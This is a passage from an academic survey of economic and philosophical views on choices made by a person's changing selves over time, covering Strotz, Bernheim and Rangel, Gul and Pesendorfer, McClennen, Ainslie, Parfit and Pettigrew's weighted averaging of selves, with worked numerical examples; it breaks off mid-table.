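Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to ignore some choices, such as those people make because they misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to London sometimes step in front of traffic because they look the wrong way. Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to find other cases, and they argue that drug cues cause a similar error by disrupting the brain's forecasts of reward.

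The pedestrian is an easy case because he wants to cross safely before, during and after. The second self in the 100-unit example hasn't misunderstood anything, since she knows how much is left and what the third self will get. To discard her choice, we would have to hold that people judge worse when a reward is close, but some people believe we appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices cannot resolve this dispute. Asking the woman which of her choices should count doesn't help, because she has to answer in advance, which makes her answer another choice made from a distance.

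They also consider discarding every choice she makes in stages and keeping only those in which one self settles everything that remains. This leaves 50/25/25 as the only optimum in the 100-unit example, because only the first self can choose between courses that differ in the first period, so no other self's choice opposes her preference between them.

The result gives the first self authority for a poor reason. Both selves could choose between 50/33.3/16.7 and 50/25/25, and they disagree, so neither course is better. If the second course is changed to 49.9/25.05/25.05, the second self dislikes it almost as much as before. But the two courses now differ by a tenth of a unit in the first period, so she could never have chosen between them, and her objection no longer counts.

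### Valuing opportunity instead of outcomes

Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, stops ranking outcomes by people's preferences. He starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value, and judges an economy by what people can choose. He does this because, as he explains in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, the best account of how people decide may turn out not to need coherent preferences, in which case we can't repair economics by correcting a few mistakes.

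In Sugden's 2004 model, rational traders compete for profit by dealing with consumers who need not be rational, and the resulting market meets his criterion. This is roughly because, if consumers would pay for an opportunity that nobody offered, a trader could profit by offering it. In *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, Sugden and Ben McQuillin extended the analysis to people with time-inconsistent preferences. They found that competitive markets still provide maximal opportunity, through voluntary exchanges between a person's selves.

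The same kind of market does worse when judged by preferences. In *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, Luttmer and Mariotti (2005) studied people who trade over three periods and can't store goods. They call an allocation efficient at the first date if no other allocation would make some people's first selves better off without making anyone else's worse off. If everyone has the same discount factors, an allocation that is efficient at the first date is still efficient at the second. By then everyone wants to consume sooner, but one person can do so only if another waits, and all of them have become impatient to the same degree.

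Markets usually fail to reach such an allocation when people can't commit themselves. How much a first self wants to save depends on how much of an extra pound her second self would spend at once. If that differs between people, they value saving differently at the margin, and some rearrangement would suit all the first selves better. The exceptions are special, such as when everyone has logarithmic utility and the same discount factors. (Luttmer and Mariotti's efficiency compares different people at one date. An allocation can pass their test while every second self wishes that her first self had saved more.)

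Sugden can accept this result, since he doesn't claim that people end up with what they prefer. But the lock is a problem for his approach. A shop that sells locks gives the first self a new opportunity, and when she uses it the second self loses one. If we count opportunities separately for each self, we have to weigh one self's gain against another's loss. If we say that the woman had the opportunity and is responsible for how she used it, we treat her as one agent. The approach also can't guide a trustee who must pay out the 100 units in fixed amounts, because he has to choose an outcome.

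### What later selves think of the past

So far the calculations have assumed that no self cares about earlier periods. Suppose instead that the second self is glad to have consumed well in the first period, so that her utility is

g ln c₁ + ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃.

She still prefers 48/32/20 to 50/33.3/16.7 if g is below about 1.2, but she accepts 45/29/26 only if g is below about 0.8. If she values the past as much as the present, she vetoes 45/29/26 because the first self would have had only 45 units instead of 50.

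No choice of hers can reveal g, because by the second period c₁ is fixed and g ln c₁ is the same for all her options. Unanimity therefore depends on preferences that no self ever has occasion to act on, although it appeared to need only each self's own preferences.

When β is one half, Caliendo and Findley need four selves for unanimous support of the long-run plan. That number rises to eight if the selves give full weight to the past, because later selves are then pleased that the early ones consumed so much.

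Bernheim and Rangel respond by calling a course optimal only if it would be optimal whatever the later selves thought of the past. In the 100-unit example, 50/25/25 meets this test because the first self would object to any alternative. Every other course fails, because the first self would prefer some alternative and we can always imagine later selves whose feelings about the past make them prefer it too. Bernheim and Rangel reached the same result by discarding choices made in stages. The second self again has no say, this time because we don't know what she thinks of the first period, although we know exactly what she thinks of the second and third.

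The past causes trouble even for someone with no present bias. Economists usually measure such a person's welfare by her first self's utility, since her later selves never want to change the plan. Peitler and Schlag prove that this practice can violate the Pareto criterion. Their proof takes selves who are indifferent to the past and compares two consumption sequences that differ only in the first two periods:

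- s = (c₁, c₂, c₃, …, cₙ)
- s′ = (c₁′, c₂′, c₃, …, cₙ)

Here c₁ is greater than c₁′, and the amounts satisfy v(c₁) + δv(c₂) = v(c₁′) + δv(c₂′), where v is the utility of consumption in one period. The first self is therefore indifferent between s and s′. But c₂′ must be greater than c₂ for the equation to hold, so the second self prefers s′. Every later self gets the same from both and is indifferent. One self prefers s′ and none prefers s, so s′ is better by the Pareto criterion, but the two are equal by the first self's utility.

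With logarithmic utility, δ at 1 and no present bias, the first self is indifferent between 40/20/40 and 20/40/40. The second self prefers 20/40/40, which gives her 40 instead of 20, and the third gets 40 either way. The long-run criterion fails in the same way, because without present bias it is identical to the first self's utility.

The proof depends on the assumption that the second self does not care about the past. If she valued the first period as much as her own, she too would be indifferent between the options, and the example would fail. Peitler and Schlag leave it to others to determine whether the assumption is realistic, then propose adding the selves' utilities on a common scale.

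In Strotz's harmony case, the selves agree only about the future. Peitler and Schlag point out what complete agreement would require. If the first self gives each period less weight than the one before, a second self who shares her ranking must care more about last year's dinners than about tonight's, and still more about those of the year before. Peitler and Schlag think this is implausible, and expect disagreement about the past to be common even among people who always keep to their plans.

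## The view that there is one agent and no society of selves

Several economists and philosophers deny that one self is restricting another when someone picks a vegetarian restaurant so that she can't order a burger, although it seems that way. They hold that she is one agent throughout, with one set of preferences or one plan. If so, nobody has to weigh one self's gain against another's loss.

### Stable tastes and changing costs

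In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker denied that a person's tastes change at all. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when people's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes. They admitted that they could not directly prove that tastes are stable, and defended the claim as the more useful assumption.

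One objection is that people acquire tastes. The more good music a man hears, for example, the more he wants to hear. Stigler and Becker replied that what he wants is "music appreciation", which he produces from listening time and skill, and that listening builds the skill. After years of practice he needs less time to produce the same appreciation, so he consumes more of it, for the same reason that he would buy more bread if the price fell.

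Heroin works the other way. The user wants euphoria, and past euphoria makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and two doses later. If he responds by cutting back from ten units to eight, his use rises from ten doses to sixteen. He is getting less euphoria, even though he seems to have a growing taste for heroin. Stigler and Becker concluded that a user who accurately foresaw all this and started anyway is better off than if someone had prevented him.

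If Stigler and Becker are right, a person's selves at different times all judge her life by the same utility function and have nothing to disagree about. They added that stable preferences, consistently applied, rule out discounting the future. The assumption would be less help in resolving the conflict between Anna and Ben, who could have identical tastes and still both want the one ticket.

But an addict with stable tastes and accurate foresight has no reason to throw away his supply, since he can just leave it alone. The economist Yuengert objects that models of this kind fail to explain why addicts deliberately reduce their own options.

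### Temptation as a cost

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain such behaviour with a single preference that stays the same. Their person cares about what she could have eaten as well as what she eats, because resisting a tempting dish is unpleasant. In the morning she chooses a menu A, and at lunchtime she chooses a dish from it. She values the menu at

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

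where x and y can each be any dish on the menu. The function u measures how good a dish is when she can have nothing else, and v measures how tempting it is. She eats the dish with the highest u + v. The formula then subtracts the v of the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not she eats it. A menu is therefore worth the u of the dish she eats, minus a cost of self-control, which is the gap in v between the most tempting dish and the one she eats.

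Suppose a salad has a u of 4 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 1 and a v of 2.

| Menu | She eats | Its u + v | Highest v on the menu | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | salad | 4 | 0 | **4** |
| Both | salad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Burger only | burger | 3 | 2 | 1 |

She eats the salad whenever it is available, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 2. In the morning she would give up to 2 units of utility to have the burger taken off the menu, and at lunchtime she would not consider this a mistake.

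If the burger's v were 4, she would eat it, because 1 + 4 is more than 4 + 0. The menu with both dishes would then be worth 1, the same as the burger alone. Doubling v changes what she eats and how much she would pay to avoid the choice, whereas doubling Ben's numbers changed none of his choices. Her choices among menus therefore fix the scale of v relative to u, while Anna's and Ben's separate choices could not fix the scale of her utility relative to his.

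The formula depends on an assumption called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. This assumption excludes some familiar experiences. Suppose she can resist a burger or an ice cream alone but finds it much harder to resist both at once. A menu of salad, burger and ice cream is then worse for her than a menu of salad and either temptation alone. Gul and Pesendorfer set such cases aside to stay close to standard theory. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that set betweenness excludes plausible forms of temptation that may matter in applications.

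### Whether the formula measures what is good for her

Gul and Pesendorfer say their model improves on Strotz's because it makes welfare judgements easier. They argue that in Strotz's theory removing an option can never be a clear improvement, because the self who would have chosen it loses. This is true in their setting, where only one later self makes a choice, but not in general. Suppose a rule forbids the second self in the 100-unit example from consuming more than 29 units. The first self's best choice is then to consume 47.3, which leaves 23.7 for the third, and all three selves prefer this to the 50/33.3/16.7 split. But selves often don't agree in this way, and we don't need agreement between selves to judge the welfare of a single tempted agent.

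In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer give two interpretations of someone who puts her money where she can't spend it until the second period. On Strotz's interpretation, her earlier self gains and her first-period self loses, because her first-period self would like to spend the money. On Gul and Pesendorfer's own interpretation, she has the same ranking in every period. She prefers the illiquid account to a liquid account that she spends at once, and prefers that to a liquid account that she struggles not to spend. She is therefore better off when she can't spend the money, even though she would spend it if she could.

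Both interpretations fit what she does, and offering her a key to the illiquid account would not help us decide between them. A present-biased self would use the key because she wanted the money, and a tempted agent might use it because having the key brought the temptation back. Paying to remove a burger that she knows she won't eat does count against Strotz's theory, which gives her no reason to do it. But Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a version of their own model can match any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's, so we can't tell from those choices whether a self has lost anything.

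If she gives in and eats the burger, the formula adds the burger's v and then subtracts it again. The meal is therefore worth 1 to her, however much she enjoys satisfying the craving, unless she allowed for that enjoyment in u, the ranking she expresses in advance, when she isn't hungry. Similarly, Ahab has only one option once the sailors pin him down, so his terror cancels out of the formula, apart from whatever he allowed for beforehand. Schelling's remark that it is easy to be brave about an iron that is nowhere near therefore applies to u. Gul and Pesendorfer have shown that one stable preference *can* explain why a person restricts herself. But treating that preference as the measure of her good still favours the ranking she makes in advance, as the long-run criterion does openly.

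### Resolute choice

Decision theorists usually explain weakness of will as a conflict between agents who each exist for a short time. According to *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* (Gold, 2013), this leaves precommitment as the only kind of self-control. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another kind, in which a resolute person adopts the plan she likes best at the outset and carries it out even if she later prefers to do something else.

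Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates this with an example the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. A man is thinking of trying an addictive drug. At the first decision point, n₀, he can refuse it (outcome c) or start. If he starts, he reaches n₁, where he can stop before it harms him (a) or carry on as an addict (b). At n₀ he prefers a to c and c to b. By n₁ the drug has changed his preferences, and he prefers b to a.

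| | At n₀ | At n₁ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, expecting to stop | Changes his mind and carries on | b: addiction |
| Sophisticated | Refuses, because he predicts that he would carry on | Never gets there | c: no drug |
| Resolute | Starts, having resolved to stop | Stops, though he would rather carry on | a: harmless use |

The resolute man gets what all three wanted most at n₀. Following his example is dangerous, because a man who wrongly believes he is resolute will also start, but will end up with b.

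McClennen thought that someone who rejects resolution loses not just a few good outcomes but the ability to commit herself to a plan in any meaningful sense. As Piper explains McClennen's reasoning in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, if a person treats each choice as though it were her first, yesterday's decision is only one more fact about her surroundings.

He recommended resolution only when each dated self finds the result at least as good as what a sophisticated person would get. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the case of a woman who streams a television series in her coffee break. At the start she prefers one episode to none, and none to two. After one episode she wants a second, and later she wishes she had stopped at one. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would watch the second and so watches none, whereas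 if she is resolute, she watches only one, which she prefers to none at all three times.

In the 100-unit example, McClennen's condition supports a resolution to consume 45/29/26, which a resolute woman could keep without a lock. It does not support a resolution to consume 50/25/25, because the second self prefers what happens without any resolution.

### Reasons to keep a plan one no longer likes

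When the first episode ends, the woman can no longer choose to watch none, so it hardly matters to her that watching one is better than watching none. "Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality" examines two attempts to explain why she should stop.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed judging a person's way of deliberating instead of her separate acts. In a story of David Hume's, two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, but the one whose field ripens first has no reason to return the favour. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help. A farmer who reliably keeps his word does better by his own preferences. He can use those preferences to compare ways of deliberating because they stay the same. The woman's preferences change, and after one episode she most prefers a way of deliberating that allows an exception today. Gauthier noted that even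 then she wants to watch only one episode tomorrow, but a rule that starts tomorrow suits her better than a rule that starts now.

McClennen's own argument appeals to cooperation between a person's selves. If the selves are separate agents, however, the later one never agreed to anything, like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested half his field unasked. If they are one agent, she has changed her mind, and it makes little sense to keep a promise to someone who no longer wants it kept. Charles Fried's vow has the same weakness, since the person who made it can always release herself.

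Perhaps her deeper desires have not changed, and her wish for a second episode does not reflect them. Then she should stop because she really wants to stop, and the resolution adds nothing. A resolution would help only if her desires supported both rankings equally well and sticking to either one saved her from watching nothing. Deeper desires can also count against a plan. A woman who made a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural may ask for one during labour, and her request may reflect what she cares about better than her plan did.

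The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a weaker requirement defended by Michael Bratman, who studies the role of plans in practical reasoning. On his view, a rational person keeps to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, because people need plans to achieve anything complicated. She also considers how she will view her choice once the plan is over. The woman on her coffee break will regret watching a second episode, which gives her a reason to stop.

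Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows why the second condition matters. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but the money arrives hours before you would have to drink it, and you keep the money even if you don't. Gauthier and McClennen held that someone who did well to adopt the plan should go through with it, a conclusion many people find absurd. You would not regret leaving the toxin undrunk, so Bratman's condition gives you no reason to drink it.

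Regret, however, is the judgement of a still later self, so Schelling's doubt about Ahab's thanks applies to it too. Bratman accepts that regret can be misguided. In more recent work he suggests that a person may be under rational pressure to change her current preferences, and he has moved away from saying that she should act against them. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the practical worry that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that a general reason for keeping resolutions may be too weak when she needs it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that she needs a resolution. Someone who surfs the web during a break from writing a memo has to stop in time to finish the memo, but she doesn't have to stop at the minute she planned.

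### Acting with one body

Christine Korsgaard argues that a person has to regard herself as one agent in order to act, whatever the metaphysics of selves. She was answering Derek Parfit, who denied that any deep fact makes someone the same person over time. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard imagines that the two halves of your brain disagree about what to do and send contradictory orders to your limbs. Neither half achieves anything until they agree, because you have only one body to act with. Deliberating requires unity too, because you choose between your desires for reasons you regard as your own, rather than waiting to see which desire is strongest.

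The same holds over time. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Careers and friendships take years, and even a trivial action takes you some way into the future, so she finds no clear content in the idea of a merely present self.

This is a good reply to the objection about cooperation, which was that the woman in her coffee break has preferences belonging only to that moment and so may have no reason to serve anyone else's. If she is halfway through writing a lecture, she already has reasons that extend beyond the break. But those reasons don't determine how much the lecture matters. She could watch the second episode, finish the lecture at midnight, and still be acting as one agent.

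Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way of making decisions together. The comparison suggests a limit to her argument, because a government can act for the whole country and still have to decide whether one citizen's gain justifies another's loss, and it may decide badly. Similarly, Schelling's warm boy and cold boy shared one body and one life, but that did not make their arrangement fair to the cold boy.

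### Lapses as precedents

The psychiatrist George Ainslie offers a reason for restraint that appeals to what the tempted self already wants. Experiments on people and animals, according to Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, show that a reward loses value with delay along a hyperbolic curve:

present value = V₀ / (1 + kD).

V₀ is the reward's value if it comes at once, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Suppose someone with a k of 1 per day can have 50 this evening or 90 tomorrow. A week beforehand, the two were worth 6.25 and 10 to her, so she planned to wait. This evening they are worth 50 and 45, so she takes the 50.

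Now suppose that she faces the same choice every week, and expects to do in the next two weeks whatever she does tonight.

| | Tonight's choice | Next week's | The week after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give in each time | 50 | 6.25 | 3.3 | 59.6 |
| Wait each time | 45 | 10 | 5.6 | **60.6** |

She now prefers to wait, though she is as impatient as before. Ainslie compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Each self treats its choice as a test case for what later selves will do, and a lapse damages her confidence in all of them.

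There is some evidence for this. Ainslie cites experiments in which people chose the larger, later reward more often after researchers pointed out that their current choice might predict their later ones, though not as often as people who had to commit to a whole series of choices at once. In another experiment, alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing that they had drunk alcohol made them crave more, but the alcohol itself did not. So a relapse after one drink may be caused more by what the drinker takes the drink to mean than by its chemical effects.

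Ainslie can also deal with the rule that makes an exception only today. The woman can safely enjoy her exception if she really believes that today is special, but she risks finding something special about every day. An addict who has broken too many such bargains may no longer believe any promise she makes to herself, which Ainslie likens to bankruptcy. He thinks Alcoholics Anonymous and similar groups ask for only one day's sobriety at a time because someone with little trust in herself can still believe a small promise.

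Precedents matter only when the choice will recur, and Ahab faces the iron only once. In the 100-unit example, the second self makes the last decision, so no later choice depends on her restraint. Ainslie's explanation also keeps the conflicting interests that Korsgaard, and Gul and Pesendorfer, wanted to do without. The selves can reach a bargain without comparing units of utility, because each considers only whether it does better by keeping to the terms, but this doesn't settle whether the terms are fair.

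### When the change is permanent

Before her coffee break, the woman wants to watch only one episode, and afterwards she wishes she had watched only one. Her regret, her deeper desires and her hopes for tomorrow all favour watching one. But Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that changes in what we value can be brief or long-lasting, abrupt or gradual.

Suppose the woman who loved travel and came to care more about her child's schooling had foreseen this change at twenty-five, and would have paid to make sure that she could never spend her savings on school fees. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can represent her, with a high u for travel and a high v for school fees. The formula would then imply that at forty-five she is better off if she can't pay the fees, and that she wants to pay them only because they tempt her. Her choices at twenty-five fit this description,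 but few people would believe it of a parent.

Resolute choice does no better. She may have resolved at twenty-five to keep travelling, but Bratman's condition gives her no reason to honour the resolution if she never regrets staying at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets aside people whom some transformation has left without lasting concerns. On Korsgaard's account she still has one life to lead, and she can lead it by adopting a new plan.

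Stigler and Becker's account is the most helpful here. Looking after a child may build up a skill in enjoying its company, as listening to music builds up a skill in enjoying music, so the woman finds the time more rewarding although her tastes are the same. That is probably part of what happens to many parents. But suppose that at twenty-five she understood exactly how much she would enjoy it and still did not want to become someone who lived that way. Stigler and Becker would have to say that some hidden cost explained her reluctance. They can always say so, because nobody can observe the skill or its cost directly. A trustee who held her savings and knew what she wanted at both ages would still have to decide how much to keep for travel.

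## The view that the selves' preferences should be averaged

The trustee could divide the woman's savings in whatever way scores best on a weighted average of her preferences at twenty-five and at forty-five. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks people should make their own decisions this way when their values change. Averaging treats the selves as a group whose members have different interests, and one might object that they are all the same person. Derek Parfit argued, however, that being the same person involves less than most of us suppose.

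### Identity as a matter of degree

In his 1973 essay *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit compared people to nations. Once we know how far England's people and institutions carried on through the Norman Conquest, we have nothing left to discover about whether the nation survived. On what he called the Complex View, a person's survival is similar. It consists in bodily and psychological continuities, which come in degrees. Most people lean towards the Simple View, on which any future person must be either me or someone else.

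Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at one time and herself at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. She can have more or fewer of these links. Continuity is an unbroken chain of them. A woman of sixty may remember nothing of a particular day when she was twenty, but if on every day since then she remembered the day before, her memory is continuous with her memory at twenty.

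Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, used this account to attack the idea that a rational person cares equally about every part of her future. He argued that if she cares about her future because of her links with it, it isn't irrational to care less about the parts where the links are weaker, even though all of her future is equally hers. In one sense, the birds outside Parfit's window were as much his relatives as his children were, but nobody would expect him to leave the birds as much money as his children.

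This reasoning supports a discount rate based on connectedness rather than time. Parfit thought the links hardly weaken between five minutes and five days, and perhaps not even over five years, though they do over fifty, so his argument does not defend someone who gives tomorrow half the weight of today. He claimed only that discounting for weaker connectedness is not irrational. A young man who causes himself great hardship in old age for a smaller pleasure now may still be acting wrongly, and Parfit suggested that we should perhaps call this immoral, even though the young man himself will suffer. He left open whether this strengthens or weakens the case for stopping the young man by force.

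In the 1973 essay, Parfit also drew conclusions about punishment and promises. A convict with few links to his earlier self who committed the crime may deserve less punishment, as a minor accomplice does. To illustrate promises, Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. The young man means to give the land to the peasants but knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. When he asks in middle age, his judgement isn't clouded, as a smoker's might be by craving, but his wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that only he could release her.

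This would avoid the weakness of Fried's vow, which is that the person who made it can always cancel it. This also explains why the wife might feel bound, but not how much her promise should count against the wishes of the man she now lives with.

Parfit's remarks on fairness bear most directly on averaging. Suppose a child must suffer some hardship that will benefit the adult he becomes by more than it harms the child. Most people find this easier to justify than a hardship that benefits somebody else. If the child has few links with the adult, we could demand fairness between them, as we would between two people. Or we could care less about who gets the benefits, both within lives and between them, and seek the greatest total. Parfit thought the Complex View gave more support to the second response, and he used this argument to partly defend utilitarians against Rawls's charge that they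 ignore the separateness of persons. But someone can accept the Complex View and still think that a miserable childhood is unfair to the child. Averaging gives the child no special protection, because a large enough gain to the adult will always outweigh the child's loss.

### Aneri's choice of career

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (published in 2019), Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. With these values, conservation suits her well enough, but she would find police work frustrating. People tend to absorb the values of their workplace, though, so if she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity much more and be happy there. Pettigrew gives her these utilities, assuming that we can measure them all on one scale.

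| | Aneri now | Later, if she joins the police | Later, if she chooses conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police work | 3 | **10** | 3 |
| Conservation work | **5** | 1 | **5** |

For each career, Pettigrew averages the utilities of the selves who would exist if Aneri chose it. Let α be the weight of her present self, and suppose she gives no weight to her past selves. Police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7. The average for conservation excludes the 1 in the table, because that is the utility she would assign to conservation as a police officer, and that self won't exist if she chooses conservation.

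In general, let s be a full description of how things might turn out, including what she will value at each time. Its aggregate utility is

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s),

where the weights α add up to 1. She then chooses the action with the highest expected value of U, using her present beliefs about how likely each s is. Pettigrew doesn't average beliefs, because he thinks that present beliefs, if they are rational, already take proper account of past and future ones. If someone decides for a group using her own well-informed beliefs, the others can't complain, since they all want the truth. They could complain if she used only her own values.

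Pettigrew considers three ways to avoid averaging. One is to hold, like Stigler and Becker, that values never really change. He accepts this for simple pleasures. If you like lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate on Fridays, you should order chocolate for Friday. For Aneri, the constant value would have to be something like getting whatever she endorses at the time. She would then have to join the police if that made her work fit her values even slightly better, however much the job changed her. Pettigrew thinks this view gives too little weight to what she values now.

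Another is to ask which values she would prefer to have. But these higher-order preferences often change along with the values they are about, and Pettigrew sees no principled reason why the higher-order preference should take priority when the two conflict. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that the idea deserves more than the three pages Pettigrew gives it, especially as he returns to it late in the book.

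The remaining alternative treats a change of values as a change of opinion about what is objectively valuable. We could then ask whether Aneri's later opinion will be better informed. If it won't be, she has no more reason to adopt it now than a man who has just eaten magic mushrooms has to believe that he is floating in outer space, even though he knows he will soon believe it. Pettigrew rejects this approach because it requires claiming that one set of values is correct, which he finds implausibly strong.

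### The argument for a weighted average

Pettigrew starts from a principle of "minimal mutilation", that the aggregate should distort the selves' own attitudes as little as possible. He then uses a dominance argument for weighted averages. If an aggregate is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self. Suppose the woman assigns travel a utility of 10 and school fees 2 at twenty-five, and reverses these at forty-five. If we tried to please both selves by assigning 10 to each option, the result, plotted on a graph, would be 8 units from each self's utilities. The simple average assigns 6 to each option and is only 5.7 units from each self's utilities.

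This is a good reason to reject aggregates that misrepresent everyone. It is a weaker reason to think that several selves should count, since giving one self a weight of 1 and the others 0 also produces a weighted average. The argument, like Harsanyi's theorem, doesn't determine the weights, so someone who thinks the planning self has authority can accept all of it.

Pettigrew averages utilities, not rankings, partly because of Arrow's theorem and partly because people can rank options alike for opposite reasons. In his example, Maura and Noni are thinking of seeing a film called *Washington*. Maura is 75 per cent sure that it is a biopic of the president, which she would rate at 3, and not a political drama, which she would rate at −5. Noni is 75 per cent sure that it is a drama, and has the opposite tastes. Each expects a utility of 1 from going and 0 from staying at home, so both want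 to go. But if we average their utilities, each kind of film gets −1, so they should stay at home.

So averaging can reject an option that everyone prefers, which a defender of unanimity would count against averaging. Rejecting the option seems reasonable here, because their agreement depends on at least one of them being badly misinformed. But the example also reveals a technical problem, since the result depends on how we describe the outcome. If we describe it only as "seeing *Washington*", the average is 1, and they should go. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about.

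### An equal-weight sum of the three selves

In the 100-unit example, suppose we add the three selves' utilities with equal weights, taking them as they stand. The first self contributes ln c₁ + 0.5 ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃, the second ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃, and the third ln c₃. The total is

ln c₁ + 1.5 ln c₂ + 2 ln c₃,

which is largest at 22.2/33.3/44.4. Without a lock, the woman consumes most in the first period and least in the last. The sum reverses that order, because all three selves care about the third period and only one cares about the first.

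One might defend this by saying that what three people want should usually prevail over what one person wants. But the first self loses consumption here because the selves, including her, care about the future. If each self cared only about her own period, the sum would recommend equal thirds, which would give the first self 11.1 units more. A woman with no present bias would choose equal thirds in the first period and keep to them without a lock, yet the sum would recommend an even more lopsided 16.7/33.3/50.

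The result also depends on what later selves think of earlier periods, which no choice of theirs can reveal.

| Weight that later selves give to past periods | Total weight on each period | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 22.2/33.3/44.4 |
| ½ | 2, 2, 2 | 33.3/33.3/33.3 |
| 1 | 3, 2.5, 2 | 40/33.3/26.7 |

We could avoid counting later consumption more than once by including only each self's satisfaction in her own period. That gives equal thirds, as the long-run criterion does. But Pettigrew can't do this in general, because his cases depend on preferences about other times. Aneri's score of 3 for police work is her present opinion of a career she hasn't begun, and the young Russian's ideals concern land he doesn't yet own.

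Pettigrew isn't committed to equal weights, and unequal ones can correct the imbalance. If the three selves have weights in the ratio 4:2:1, the sum is highest when each period gets a third, even if later selves don't care about the past. But we would be choosing those weights because we already liked equal thirds. The equal-weight sum seems defective for dividing consumption between periods, and the rule itself gives us no way to choose the repair.

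### Whether past selves count

Suppose the woman follows the plan and consumes 22.2 units in the first period. If her second self averages only the selves who remain, she maximises ln c₂ + 1.5 ln c₃, and divides the other 77.8 units into 31.1 and 46.7 instead of the planned 33.3 and 44.4. Leaving out the past self makes her break the plan by saving *more*. If she still counts the first self's preferences, she keeps to the plan.

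Giving every past self equal weight would be strange, however. Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest in it and is now committed to particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Few people would say she should join the band because she has spent more years wanting music.

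Pettigrew thinks past selves have a claim on us when we are justly benefiting from sacrifices they made. He takes a principle about what people owe each other for such sacrifices and applies it to one person's selves. Blandine has no reason to join the band merely because she wanted to for years. But if her younger selves gave up their evenings to earn the money that will pay for her degree, they may have some claim on her. In the 100-unit example, the first self consumed 22.2 units when she would have liked 50, and left the rest to her later selves. By Pettigrew's principle, the second self has a reason to respect the first self's wishes, and doing so also keeps the plan stable.

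### Weights that follow connectedness

Pettigrew adapts Parfit's idea and gives more weight to future selves with closer psychological connections to the present self, including similar values. This helps Aneri be steadfast, because a future self who was a police officer with very different values would count for less. A good enough alternative can still outweigh her present values.

Burri, in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), doubts that this gives people enough guidance. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can make a binding decision now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should give to charity, and connectedness supports this because Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired self. But Burri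 imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. Connectedness favours her present self too, so she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable to give more weight to the morally better preference. Pettigrew's theory allows that, because it requires only that the weights add up to 1, but for the same reason it doesn't determine what Fernanda should do. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, because she believes no work in decision theory could do much better.

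Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, makes a more technical objection to discounting by connectedness. Different links fade at different rates. In his deliberately extreme example, Alice loses half of her remaining memory links and a fifth of her remaining character links each day. Her overall rate of loss slows because the links that last are mostly traits of character. If memories and traits start with equal weight, a unit of well-being two days away is worth 0.68 of a unit one day away, and one three days away is worth 0.72 of a unit two days away. Her discounting is therefore not exponential, and if she discounts in the same way every day, she will go back on her plans, as Strotz showed.

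Someone can exploit this. Ahmed uses larger differences to make the loss easy to see. Suppose that on Monday Alice values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but by Tuesday she values it at only 0.2.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts with | 60 | 60 |
| On Monday she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday | 40 | 90 |
| On Tuesday she gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday | 50 | 50 |

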